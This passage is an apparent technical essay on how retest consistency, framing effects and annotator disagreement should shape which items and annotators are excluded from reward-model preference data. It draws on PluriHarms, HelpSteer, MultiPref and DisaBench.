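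Ghafouri and colleagues searched these prompts for pairs with similar text by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text. Seven pairs had a similarity of at least 0.70, where 1 is the maximum. One researcher judged that the prompts in three pairs were equivalent and that, in each of the other four, one prompt deserved a higher harm rating than the other.

| Pair | Researcher's expectation | Average ratings | Mean shift | Inconsistent |
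|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | Equal | 6.2 and 6.2 | 0.0 | 5.0% |
| Security research | Equal | 48.2 and 49.3 | +1.1 | 22.2% |
| Nuclear reactor | Equal | 79.6 and 64.7 | −14.9 | 24.2% |
| Gaining young people's trust online | First higher | 85.9 and 79.5 | −6.3 | 3.0% |
| Student records | Second higher | 28.4 and 51.1 | +22.7 | 7.4% |
| Cruelty to a cat | Second higher | 68.2 and 74.2 | +5.9 | 10.0% |
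| Self-injury | Second higher | 63.1 and 68.4 | +5.3 | 11.2% |

In the last column, "inconsistent" means a change of more than 30 points for the top three pairs. For the other four, it means someone rated the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

The three equivalent pairs yielded 281 observations, each containing one person's ratings of both prompts. The ratings differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of observations, by 16 to 30 in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. Everyone rated every prompt, so there should have been 300 observations, but the paper doesn't explain the missing 19.

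Group averages can hide large changes in individual ratings. Both prompts in the security-research pair ask how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, and 20 of 90 annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points. Both prompts in the reactor pair ask how to run a nuclear reactor unsafely, in different technical language, and 22 of 91 annotators changed by that much. Yet the average moved by only 1.1 points for the security pair, compared with 14.9 for the reactor pair. A comparison of averages would pick out the reactor pair and miss the security pair, and with a strict cut-off of 15 points it would miss both. The 20 large changes on the security pair probably went in both directions, because they alone would have moved the average by about seven points if they had all gone the same way.

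However, missing the security pair might not be a mistake. If the wording had no effect and people's ratings were simply unstable, we would expect large changes that cancel out. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so we have no baseline to compare with the 22.2%. The reactor pair is stronger evidence of a wording effect, because random instability should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them, and with 91 people it is unlikely to produce an average shift of 14.9 points.

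The low figure for the executives pair is also easy to misread, because its two prompts, both about where bank executives studied, averaged 6.2 out of 100, which left little room for ratings to change. Ratings near the middle of the scale have more room to move in both directions. A filter on framing sensitivity would therefore tend to keep obviously harmless and obviously harmful prompts and drop borderline ones. This would work against the purpose of PluriHarms, which was designed to take 64% of its prompts from the middle three of eleven intended levels of harm.

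### Two definitions of consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues define a consistent annotator in two incompatible ways for the four pairs that the researcher expected to differ. The ratings must differ in the expected direction by no more than 15 points according to the main text, but by more than 15 according to the appendix.

The results fit the appendix. The student-records pair has by far the largest average shift and also the most consistent annotators (49.5%), which would make little sense if consistency required a small difference. On the appendix's reading, 27.0% of the 392 observations on these pairs were consistent, 7.9% shifted more than 15 points in the wrong direction, and 65.1% stayed within 15 points. So the most common response was to rate the two prompts about the same, even though the researcher thought one was clearly worse.

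The appendix's definition also undermines one of the paper's headline figures, that people rated 36% of similar pairs in PluriHarms inconsistently (240 of 673 observations). That count includes every difference of at least 15 points, in either direction, on all seven pairs. In about 106 of the 240 cases, people rated the more harmful prompt higher, as the researcher expected, and the appendix counts those cases as consistent.

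### Judging whether two versions are equivalent

A framing test depends on correctly judging that the two versions mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher made these interpretive judgments and that independent checks would help. The three pairs they treat as equivalent show how hard this judgment is.

In the executives pair, one prompt is about which degrees are common among a bank's senior executives, and the other is about where its current chief executive went to college. The questions have different answers and are equivalent only in the rating they deserve, because neither is harmful.

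In the security-research pair, one prompt asks how a researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them". The other comes from someone studying penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for security flaws) who wants detailed steps. An annotator could reasonably rate the second prompt higher because it asks for more detail and leaves out the promise not to exploit anything, or lower because the user explains why they want to know. Either way, the annotator would be responding to what the prompt says.

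The reactor prompts are closer to equivalent, but one sounds more like an ordinary engineering goal, and an annotator who knows nothing about reactors might not recognise the danger. One person rated the two prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a constructed preference, but the 0 could equally be an error by someone who cares deeply about reactor safety. They suggest elsewhere that comparing annotators' ratings with an expert's could identify content that annotators don't know enough to judge. If the expert confirms that both requests are dangerous, both should keep a high rating. Excluding the pair would remove two dangerous requests from the training data, along with the ratings of the 58% of annotators who scored them about the same.

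Another reason for caution is that two PluriHarms prompts that look like paraphrases may have been written to differ in harm. Li and colleagues started with 5,692 prompts and had a language model write eleven variants of each, keeping the topic the same while raising the risk step by step. They then selected 150 variants, with at most two from the same starting prompt. Neither paper reports which starting prompts the seven pairs came from, but both student-records prompts name the same school, which suggests that they came from the same one.

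Similarity scores can't establish whether two prompts are equivalent either. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used embeddings to find prompts that look alike but need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. It kept pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, on the grounds that they are similar but not equivalent. The two studies used different embedding models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a similarity of 0.70 can only identify candidates, and a person has to read each pair.

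Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small follow-up survey in which 15 participants rated two framing pairs adapted from PluriHarms. One was the security-research pair, whose two wordings may differ in meaning. Average ratings shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one of them. About 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more.

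These figures seem inconsistent. The reported average and standard deviation (11.5) imply that one of the pairs shifted by at least 25.7 points. But if only two people changed by 15 points or more, the average shift could be at most about 25.3, which would require both to cross the entire scale and the other 13 to move 14 points in the same direction. Until someone clarifies the calculation, the survey adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

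### When the wording states a purpose

Wording is hardest to separate from substance in the self-injury pair. Both prompts ask about household objects that people use to injure themselves, but one adds that the user wants to understand the risks in order to avoid them. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this purpose as a real difference and expect the prompt without it to get a higher rating. That prompt's average rating was 5.3 points higher, but 67.3% of annotators rated the two prompts within 15 points of each other.

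Those annotators may have read carelessly, or they may have had a good reason. The instructions told them to imagine that the AI system gives a helpful and accurate response, so the information would be much the same in both cases, and anyone can claim good intentions. An annotator who considers what the answer could be used for might ignore the stated purpose, while one who considers who is likely to be asking would take it into account. The 11.2% who rated the protective version more than 15 points *higher* could have been inattentive, or they may have found the added explanation suspicious.

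Whether the purpose counts as wording or substance therefore depends on what the developer wants the reward model to learn. If the model should respond differently to people who explain why they are asking, it needs examples that differ only in that explanation. An exclusion rule that treats the explanation as surface wording would remove those examples.

Suppose a developer has ten pairs of prompts, and the prompts in each pair differ only in whether they state a protective purpose. Stating the purpose lowers the harm rating by 20 points in six pairs and makes no difference in the other four, so the average reduction is 12 points. If the developer drops every pair with a shift of more than 15 points, only the four pairs with no effect remain, and a reward model trained on them would learn that a stated purpose never matters.

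Reward models can struggle to learn small but meaningful differences even when the data include them. Shen and colleagues tested whether a reward model could pick the right response to a prompt when the alternative was the response to a similar prompt. The model, built on a 7-billion-parameter language model now several generations old, chose correctly 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with about 83% for people. Newer models may do much better, but removing items where a few words change the right answer would remove the examples they need to learn these differences.

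### What consistent choices reveal

Suppose a developer has established that two wordings mean the same thing, but some annotators answer them differently. If the developer excludes the answers that changed, only the preferences of annotators who didn't switch remain, and these may not represent everyone's.

Economists have studied the same problem. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) consider choices that vary with seemingly arbitrary features of a situation. They illustrate their methods with pension plans that enrol employees unless they opt out. They show that, under plausible restrictions, a researcher can use choices made under different frames to identify the preferences of people who choose consistently, either exactly or within a range. To recover the preferences of the whole population, the researcher must also know how preferences are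 related to sensitivity to the frame.

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B twice, under two equivalent questions. Seventy choose A under the first question and 40 under the second. Assume for now that the first question can only push people towards A, and that answers are otherwise stable. Then 40 people choose A both times, 30 choose B both times, and 30 switch. Among the 70 who are consistent, 57% prefer A.

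The share of all 100 who prefer A depends on the 30 who switched. It is 40% if none of them really prefers A and 70% if all of them do. Excluding their answers means assuming that they are divided between A and B in the same proportion as the other 70, which is the only case in which the share is 57%.

A developer could instead keep both answers from everyone. That gives 110 choices of A out of 200, or 55%, which treats the people who switched as evenly divided. The two methods give nearly the same result here. But suppose 60 people always choose A and the other 40 switch. Excluding the answers that changed leaves 100% support for A, while keeping all the answers gives 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 80% corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4, whereas unanimous support puts no upper limit on the gap.

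People who switch probably differ from everyone else. Wording that slightly favours one option is most likely to change the answers of people who find A and B nearly equal, so excluding them would tend to exaggerate the winner's lead. Sensitivity may also be related to which side people favour. In PluriHarms, annotators with high inconsistency ratios gave lower harm ratings on average. That ratio doesn't measure framing sensitivity, but if framing sensitivity were linked to people's views in the same way, excluding sensitive annotators would shift the result towards one side.

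The assumption that the wording pushes everyone in the same direction matters most when different people see different versions, because the developer then knows only that 70% chose A in one group and 40% in the other. If the wording can push people either way, the share who would choose A under both versions could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and support for A among consistent people could be from 57% to 100%. Large changes seem to have gone in both directions in the security-research pair, which suggests that a developer shouldn't take this assumption for granted.

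When the same people answer both questions, the developer can see who switched and doesn't need the assumption. But retest noise still affects the result, because some people who guess will look consistent by chance.

### Alternatives to dropping the item

If the problem is the question put to annotators, the simplest alternative is for the developer to write two or more equivalent versions and assign them at random, so that no single wording affects all the data. When several people already judge each item, this adds almost no work beyond writing the questions. In the example with 100 annotators, A would get 70% of the choices with only the first question, 40% with only the second, and about 55% with annotators split evenly between them. Random assignment can't correct a bias that all the versions share.

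Balancing isn't enough when the prompt itself varies, because the reward model is trained on each version with its own rating and can learn the difference. A developer who is confident that the versions are equivalent can give each one the average of their ratings. For the reactor pair, both prompts would get about 72 instead of 80 and 65. When the same annotators rate both versions, averaging also halves the variance of any independent noise. But if annotators failed to recognise the danger in one version, averaging lowers the correct rating as well as raising the mistaken one. An expert's rating would be better in that case.

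Paraphrase augmentation creates additional training examples by automatically rewriting a prompt or response and keeping the original human label, which encourages the reward model to ignore the change. Shen and colleagues replaced words in the responses with synonyms. They made five altered versions of each example and trained on one of them in place of the original, so training took no longer. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.5% when the model chose the right response for a prompt, and from 49.4% to 53.7% when it chose the right prompt for a response. These are small gains in matching prompts with responses, and they don't show that the models became less sensitive to framing. Augmentation also assumes that people would have given the new text the same label. If a paraphrase tool drops the words "without exploiting them" from the security prompt, the developer will be training the model to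 ignore a difference that may matter.

Rewriting takes more work but can remove the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend collecting a first round of ratings with checks built in, revising the items, instructions or criteria that cause problems, and then asking annotators again. With five annotators at $0.50 per judgment, each revised item would cost $2.50 plus the time to rewrite it. A vague question such as "How harmful is this?" may need to be split into two, one about how severe the harm would be and one about how likely it is.

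With prompts from real users, however, replacing an ambiguous prompt with a clear one removes wording that people will continue to use with the deployed model, just as exclusion would. The developer can instead keep the original and add versions that state different purposes, each with its own ratings. For the self-injury question, one version could say that the user is a parent making a home safer, and another could give no reason. If annotators rate the two differently, the reward model can learn from that difference. Otherwise, the developer learns that the stated purpose made little difference to the annotators.

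## Majority inconsistency and how it differs from disagreement

The third exclusion rule drops items on which most annotators contradict themselves. It needs the same repeated judgments as retest agreement, but the developer counts them by item instead of by person. An item's reliability is the share of its annotators who repeat their own answer:

$$\text{item reliability} = \frac{\text{annotators who give the same answer twice}}{\text{annotators who judge the item twice}}$$

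If ten people compare the same two responses twice and seven of them each make the same choice both times, the item's reliability is 70%. Majority inconsistency means a reliability below 50%, so at least six of the ten would have to change their answer.

### Why one half is an awkward threshold

With two options and independent answers, every item has an expected reliability of at least 50%, the rate for guessing. An item's observed reliability falls below 50% either by chance or because something makes people switch their answers.

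With five annotators per item, chance plays a large part. The table assumes that all five have the same preference.

| Chance of choosing A each time | Expected item reliability | Chance that at least 3 of 5 switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 46% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 28% |
| 90% | 82% | 4% |

The rule would therefore keep half of the items on which everyone guesses and drop more than a quarter of those on which everyone has a 75% preference. Adding annotators reduces only the second error. With 25 per item, it falls from 28% to about 10%, but the rule still keeps half of the guessed items. A reliability close to one half is better evidence of guessing than one far below it, although a 60% preference looks almost the same as guessing.

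For ratings, the result depends on the tolerance. If five people each pick two numbers at random from 0 to 100 and the tolerance is 15 points, at least three will contradict themselves about 86% of the time. The rule therefore detects most guessing, but it can also exclude items whose raters are merely imprecise. If the change between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points, expected reliability is 45% with a tolerance of 15 and 58% with a tolerance of 20, so the same item would tend to fail at 15 and pass at 20.

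### Stability within people and agreement between them

Disagreement means that different people give different answers, whether or not each of them is stable. Combining the two properties gives four cases, shown here for ten people choosing between responses A and B:

| | Annotators agree with one another | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Most repeat their answer** | Nine choose A both times: a clear preference | Five always choose A and five always choose B: a divided group |
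| **Most switch** | Nine choose A the first time and nine choose B the second: something changed for everyone | Five choose A each time, but mostly different people: no stable preference |

The bottom-left case is easy to overlook because annotators agree closely in both rounds. It could arise if the developer revised the instructions between rounds, or if annotators learned that response A contained an error. The second round's judgment may then be right, and deleting the item would discard it along with the outdated one.

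The two cases on the right can produce identical totals. In one, five people choose A, five choose B, and everyone gives the same answer a week later, so item reliability is 100%. In the other, four of the people who chose A switch to B and four of those who chose B switch to A. The totals are still five and five, but reliability is 20%.

Developers can distinguish these versions only if they collect at least two rounds of labels and record who gave each answer. Many public datasets include only a combined label for each item, so their users cannot compare each annotator's answers across rounds, even if the original annotators judged the item twice.

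If all ten people were guessing, eight or more would switch their answers only about 5% of the time, so reliability this low suggests a systematic cause. For example, the eight may have clicked by position, four always choosing the left response and four the right, while the responses swapped sides between rounds. The developer should then fix the task or screen the annotators, because the same habit will affect their other answers.

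A Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of zero to both versions, so self-contradiction does little harm when this pair has ten votes. It matters more when a pair has only one vote, because a guess is then recorded as a win.

### Why developers can seldom apply the rule

Most projects don't collect enough judgments to measure an item's reliability. In the costing example by Ghafouri and colleagues, each of the 10,000 items has only one annotator. Repeating 5% of them gives 500 items a second judgment by the same person, so the measured reliability of each can only be 0% or 100%. The other 9,500 items have no measured reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such light checking cannot identify problematic items. Even the larger retest they propose for research datasets would leave each item in this example with one annotator.

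The project needs ten judgments per item for five annotators to each judge it twice. It already has one, so each suspect item needs nine more, which cost $4.50 at $0.50 per judgment. Checking 1,000 suspect items would cost $4,500, nearly doubling the $5,000 budget. Checking all 10,000 items would cost $45,000.

It is cheaper to start with items that have already failed a repeat. If 100 of the 500 fail, eight further judgments on each would cost $400. However, the result is biased if the original failure counts as one of the five. When everyone has a 75% preference, the chance that at least three of five annotators switch rises from 28% to 48% if the developer already knows that one did. Using five new annotators avoids this bias and costs $5 per item.

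PluriHarms has no repeat ratings, and those in PRISM come from individual participants' own conversations, so neither dataset allows good estimates of item reliability. Having the original 100 annotators re-rate even 20 PluriHarms prompts would require 2,000 extra ratings and give much better estimates.

### What near-ties teach a reward model

A near-tie is a pair of responses that annotators find about equally good. Annotators may call it a tie, prefer one response slightly, or split evenly because each finds the choice close. Many will change their answers on a retest, so a rule based on majority inconsistency will tend to remove near-ties.

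Near-tied pairs are useful because they show which differences don't matter. Imagine 100 pairs of responses that differ only in whether they end with a friendly closing line. Annotators prefer the version with the line in 30 pairs and the version without it in 10, and the other 60 are near-ties. If each near-tie counts as half a win for either side, the closing line wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.4. If the near-ties are removed, it wins 30 of 40, and the gap rises to about 1.1. The reward model would then overestimate the line's value, giving the language model a stronger incentive to add it.

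This argument is based on how the loss works, not on an experimental result. Developers also have good reason to be careful with near-ties, because a single label per pair turns an almost random choice into a full win for one response. But they could keep every annotator's vote, or train towards a 50% probability, instead of deleting these pairs.

### How the HelpSteer filters treat disagreement

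NVIDIA took its filter for HelpSteer3-Preference from an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and reported how much the filter removed from that earlier dataset. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also had three to five people compare each pair of responses in the earlier dataset on a scale from −3 to 3. They left out zero because they wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of choosing a neutral rating. Some annotators still wrote in their justifications that the two responses were equal.

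The first step, which discards a pair if its three closest judgments span more than two points, removed 10% of pairs. The team then excluded 22% of the remaining pairs because their averages rounded to zero, reasoning that an average near zero indicates low confidence and might add noise to training. Together, the two steps removed about 30% of pairs and left 7,118.

The three remaining judgments can differ by at most two points, so if they favour different responses, each must be −1 or 1. Their average then rounds to zero, and the pair is excluded. Every pair left for training therefore has three judgments in favour of the same response, with no dissenting vote to limit the score gap.

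A pair can pass the filter despite strong disagreement, because the first step discards outlying judgments. Suppose five people give −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3. The three closest are 2, 2 and 3, so the pair enters the training data as a clear preference for the second response, although two of the five thought the first was much better. By contrast, a pair that three people rate −1, −1 and 1 is excluded, even though they broadly agree that the responses are close.

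The two-point limit can never remove a pair with five valid judgments, because at least three must fall on the same side of zero, and any three on the same side lie within two points of one another. Five people answering at random will therefore always produce a usable training pair. Three people answering at random will produce one 25% of the time, so how strict the filter is depends on how many people judged the pair.

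Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first filtering step and 0.878 after the second. But removing outlying judgments and divided pairs would raise this figure even if the remaining labels were no more valid. The 352 pairs the team used for validation had also passed the filter, so they couldn't show how the reward model scored near-ties.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues described disagreements above the limit as a sign that a task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This time they released the near-ties with the dataset, so other researchers can test their effect.

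Near-ties are more common in the multilingual part of the dataset, where preferences cluster near zero, than in the general, science and coding parts, where preferences cluster near −2 and 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that one annotation vendor may have encouraged firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because the vendor with the firmer judgments also supplied HelpSteer2-Preference, where preferences cluster near zero, and the coding prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones. Whatever the cause, removing near-ties changes the mix of tasks as well as the amount of noise.

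In the table of four cases, these disagreement filters mainly remove items from the right-hand column, while a majority-inconsistency rule removes the bottom row. If annotators disagree with each other about an item but each always repeats their own answer, a disagreement filter would remove the item and a majority-inconsistency rule would keep it.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the kind of disagreement that these filters discard. They obtained individual judgments for two datasets: MultiPref, with four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, including pairs left out of its public release. They called preferences diverging when annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight, which excludes most near-ties. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24%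 in HelpSteer2.

The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common were:

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
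| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, an instruction with two valid readings. One response described the server's qualities, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators could reasonably prefer either.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than annotator error. The examples support treating many contested pairs as meaningful, but the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the same annotators to judge them again. If one response is much longer, length will seem a plausible cause whether an annotator always prefers short answers or picked the short one on a whim. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa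 of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on these datasets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter language model. For one trained on averaged helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 for pairs with high agreement, 1.22 for pairs with diverging preferences, and 0.86 for pairs that most annotators considered tied. When annotators strongly favoured opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, or 85% of the gap for high-agreement pairs, so the model still favoured one response fairly clearly.

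Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident. On agreed ties in MultiPref, the average probability assigned to the higher-scoring response fell from 66% to 58%. An ideal model would assign 50%, which is also the lowest possible value because the measure always uses the higher-scoring response. On agreed preferences, the probability fell from 79% to 67%, so the model also became less confident where confidence was justified. Accuracy at predicting individual choices hardly changed, at 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with all labels. Discarding minority votes can therefore inflate confidence without much gain in accuracy, although this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of near-ties.

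Keeping all the labels still doesn't allow one score per response to represent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested distributional reward models, which predict a range of rewards for each response. In their main version, the rewards follow normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, and the difference between two responses follows

$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal N\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

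Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. In training, the researchers set it higher when more annotators called the pair a tie. A reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the reward distributions so that the predicted shares match the annotators' labels.

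This lets the model distinguish a near-tie from a contested pair. When a pair's average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of people will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that only 13% will, while 31% will strongly prefer A and 31% will strongly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model assigns a gap of zero in both cases.

The improvement was modest. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a high-agreement pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels were right 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. The main distributional model reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted preferences with almost the same accuracy as the Bradley-Terry models. A version that predicted the full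 spread of helpfulness ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2.

These models offer an alternative to deleting contested pairs, but they don't measure item reliability. A wide distribution could come from people with firm, opposing views or from people who would all answer differently if asked again. A model trained on one judgment per person can't distinguish the two.

### What an evaluation loses without disputed cases

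For evaluation, Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks scored by a language model use only examples on which people agree. The judge they tested picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged, about as often as in pairs on which they agreed (73.1%), so it could penalise a model for a response that many people would prefer. But dropping disputed cases can bias estimates of how often a model causes harm.

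Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, show how large the difference can be. They tested three language models on 175 prompts about disability, producing 525 responses. Four annotators with experience of disability labelled the responses as harmful or safe, two to each response. The two labels matched on 382 responses and differed on 143. A fifth person, with expertise in probing AI systems for failures, settled the disputed cases, judging 57 of them harmful.

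The harm rate was 17.5% among agreed cases and 23.6% after adjudication. The adjudicator judged 40% of disputed responses harmful, more than twice the rate among agreed ones. The rate rose by about six percentage points for each model, so the models' ranking stayed the same.

Disputes were also more common for some harms than others. Annotators disagreed on a third of responses involving denial of human rights or advice about identity, such as encouraging someone to hide a disability. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. An evaluation that used only the cases annotators agreed on would therefore give less weight to some of the subtler harms that Kim and colleagues designed the benchmark to find.

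The adjudicated harm rate depends heavily on one person's judgement. It would be 12.8% if every disputed response were safe and 40% if every one were harmful. No annotator labelled the same response twice, so the study doesn't establish whether the differences between annotators were stable. Some may have been, since each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to prompts in categories that matched their own experience of disability.

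### Which items to drop and which to keep

Low reliability is a reason to read an item, since its content often makes it easier to decide whether to keep it. Routine greetings are good candidates for removal if both replies are polite and serve the same purpose. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend filtering out such generic content or using it only for basic quality checks. If a project must include it, they suggest asking whether a reply is acceptable instead of asking for a fine-grained score. A polite greeting paired with an insulting one should stay, since people are likely to have a stable preference between them.

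When a prompt lacks necessary input, the decision to exclude a pair should also depend on the responses. If a user asks for a summary of an attached article but the article is missing, annotators have no basis for choosing between two invented summaries, and the pair should be excluded. If one response points out that the article is missing and the other invents a summary, the pair provides an important training signal. Unreliable labels on that pair would suggest that the annotation instructions don't explain how to treat missing information.

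A developer can find many of these items without a retest by letting annotators report the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and checking the items where annotators often choose it. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines let annotators flag a task instead of rating it, for example when it required a language they weren't expected to know. Short written reasons also help distinguish near-ties ("Both are fine") from faulty prompts ("I can't tell what the user wants").

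Contested value questions should usually stay in the dataset even when many annotators change their answers. One PRISM participant scored the same neutral reply 87 one time and 54 another, in response to a question about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The reply may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. If most annotators reacted this way, the item would meet the definition of majority inconsistency, but deleting it would remove evidence about how people weigh balance against directness. The developer could ask about those two qualities separately, or tell annotators which one to prioritise. If each annotator then gives the same answer twice but they still disagree with one another, the reward model should represent that disagreement.

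## Localised failures: when to exclude and when to down-weight

Reading items one by one is practical only if a manageable number of them cause most of the failures, and dropping annotators makes sense only if the developer can identify those who cause most of the failures. Ghafouri and colleagues call such failures localised.

The overall rate of self-contradiction doesn't show whether failures are localised. Suppose annotators contradict their earlier answer on 10% of repeated comparisons. Any of these situations would produce that figure:

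- One annotator in five is a bot or a person clicking at random, and the others never contradict themselves.
- One item in five is broken, for example because it asks about an attachment that nobody can open, and everyone guesses on it.
- Everyone reverses about 5% of their answers by mistake, on all kinds of items.

A developer can remove an annotator who clicks at random or an item that is broken. When all annotators make occasional mistakes, there is no distinct group to remove, and excluding those with the lowest scores would mostly remove people who were unlucky.

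### Testing whether failures are localised

One test is the shape of the distribution of consistency scores. If every annotator has a true retest agreement of 90% and judges 20 repeated pairs, chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, which is enough to explain scores from 77% to 100%. Annotators who click at random would form a separate cluster around 50%. A pass mark of 15 out of 20 would remove 98% of them and only 1% of the others.

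Another test splits the variation in consistency into differences between annotators, differences between items or themes, and a residual. A large annotator component suggests that some people are generally less consistent than others. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, use this kind of decomposition to look for spammers, whom they sort into three types by behaviour.

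The developer should also check whether flagged annotators contradict themselves on every theme, as a bot will, or only on some. Someone who is inconsistent only on legal questions may still be a good judge of cooking advice.

### Applying the tests to PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues found no separate cluster of bad annotators in PluriHarms. The average inconsistency ratio varied continuously from person to person. But PluriHarms had already excluded eight people who failed attention checks, so the most obvious cases were gone.

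Such a cluster is also hard to detect from the ratio. The published figures imply that annotators' average ratios centre on about 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. An annotator who entered random numbers would tend towards a ratio of 1, which is only about one and a half standard deviations above the centre, so a few such annotators would be hard to distinguish from the rest.

The variance components come from a statistical model of 2,216 ratios from 97 annotators, or about 23 themes per person:

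| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 0.008 | 11% |
| Harm theme | 0.036 | 51% |
| Residual | 0.026 | 37% |

Taken at face value, these figures are evidence against dropping annotators. If annotator effects are normally distributed, removing the worst 10% would lower the average ratio by less than 0.02. After adjusting for theme, an annotator's ratios in two different themes correlate at only 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.026), or about 0.24. Someone whose ratio is 0.30 above average on privacy would therefore be expected to be only 0.07 above average on violence.

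Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict the ratio from age, education, politics, personality and other traits, but found no useful predictor. They conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. Developers can still identify them later from their repeated answers.

However, the ratio also rises when a theme mixes mild and severe prompts, which could explain much of the 51%. PluriHarms therefore gives no good reason to drop annotators or themes, but it also doesn't show that real inconsistency is spread evenly. Testing that would require running the same analysis on repeated judgments.

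### How much information exclusion removes

Retest agreement can tell a developer roughly how much an annotator's labels are worth. Suppose an annotator knows which response they prefer but reverses the answer by mistake with probability e. On a clear pair, two answers match if both are correct or both are reversed, so retest agreement is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Now take a close pair, for which an error-free annotator would choose response A with probability ½ + d, where d is small. With reversals, the probability becomes

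$$\left(\tfrac12+d\right)(1-e)+\left(\tfrac12-d\right)e=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\,d$$

The errors shrink the signal from d to (1 − 2e)d, while the random variation in each label stays almost the same. The number of labels needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size, so each label carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as an error-free one. Expanding the formula for A shows that

$$(1-2e)^2 = 1-4e+4e^2 = 2A-1$$

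An annotator with 80% retest agreement therefore supplies 60% as much information per label as an error-free annotator. At 60% agreement the figure is 20%, and at 50% it is zero. Dropping 1,000 labels from an annotator with 80% agreement loses as much information as dropping 600 error-free labels.

In the earlier example, 90 annotators had a true agreement of 80% and ten had 60%. A pass mark of 14 out of 20 excluded about eight of the better annotators and seven or eight of the worse ones. This removed about 11% of the information in the dataset, and three-quarters of that loss came from the better annotators.

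The 2A − 1 rule applies to close pairs. When an error-free annotator would choose one response 90% of the time, a label from someone with 80% retest agreement carries about 35% as much information as a perfect one, rather than the 60% given by the rule. Such lopsided pairs need fewer labels to establish which response is better, but errors obscure the size of the gap more than they do on close pairs.

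### When the formula fails

The developer has to measure A on clear pairs. On a closer pair, an annotator who never makes a mistake but prefers one response only 75% of the time will repeat their choice 62.5% of the time, and the formula would wrongly value their labels at 25%.

The errors also have to be independent between the two occasions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model carelessness differently. In their model, an annotator takes care over a share η of items and guesses on the rest, and someone who is careless about an item is careless both times. If careful answers always match, A = (1 + η)/2, so η = 2A − 1. But each label then carries only η² as much information as a perfect one:

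| Retest agreement on clear pairs | Information per label if slips are independent | Information per label if carelessness affects both answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 60% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Misclicks and brief lapses fit the middle column. An annotator who skips long responses, and skips the same ones the second time, fits the right-hand column. A developer can look for this by checking whether an annotator's reversals mainly involve long or technical items.

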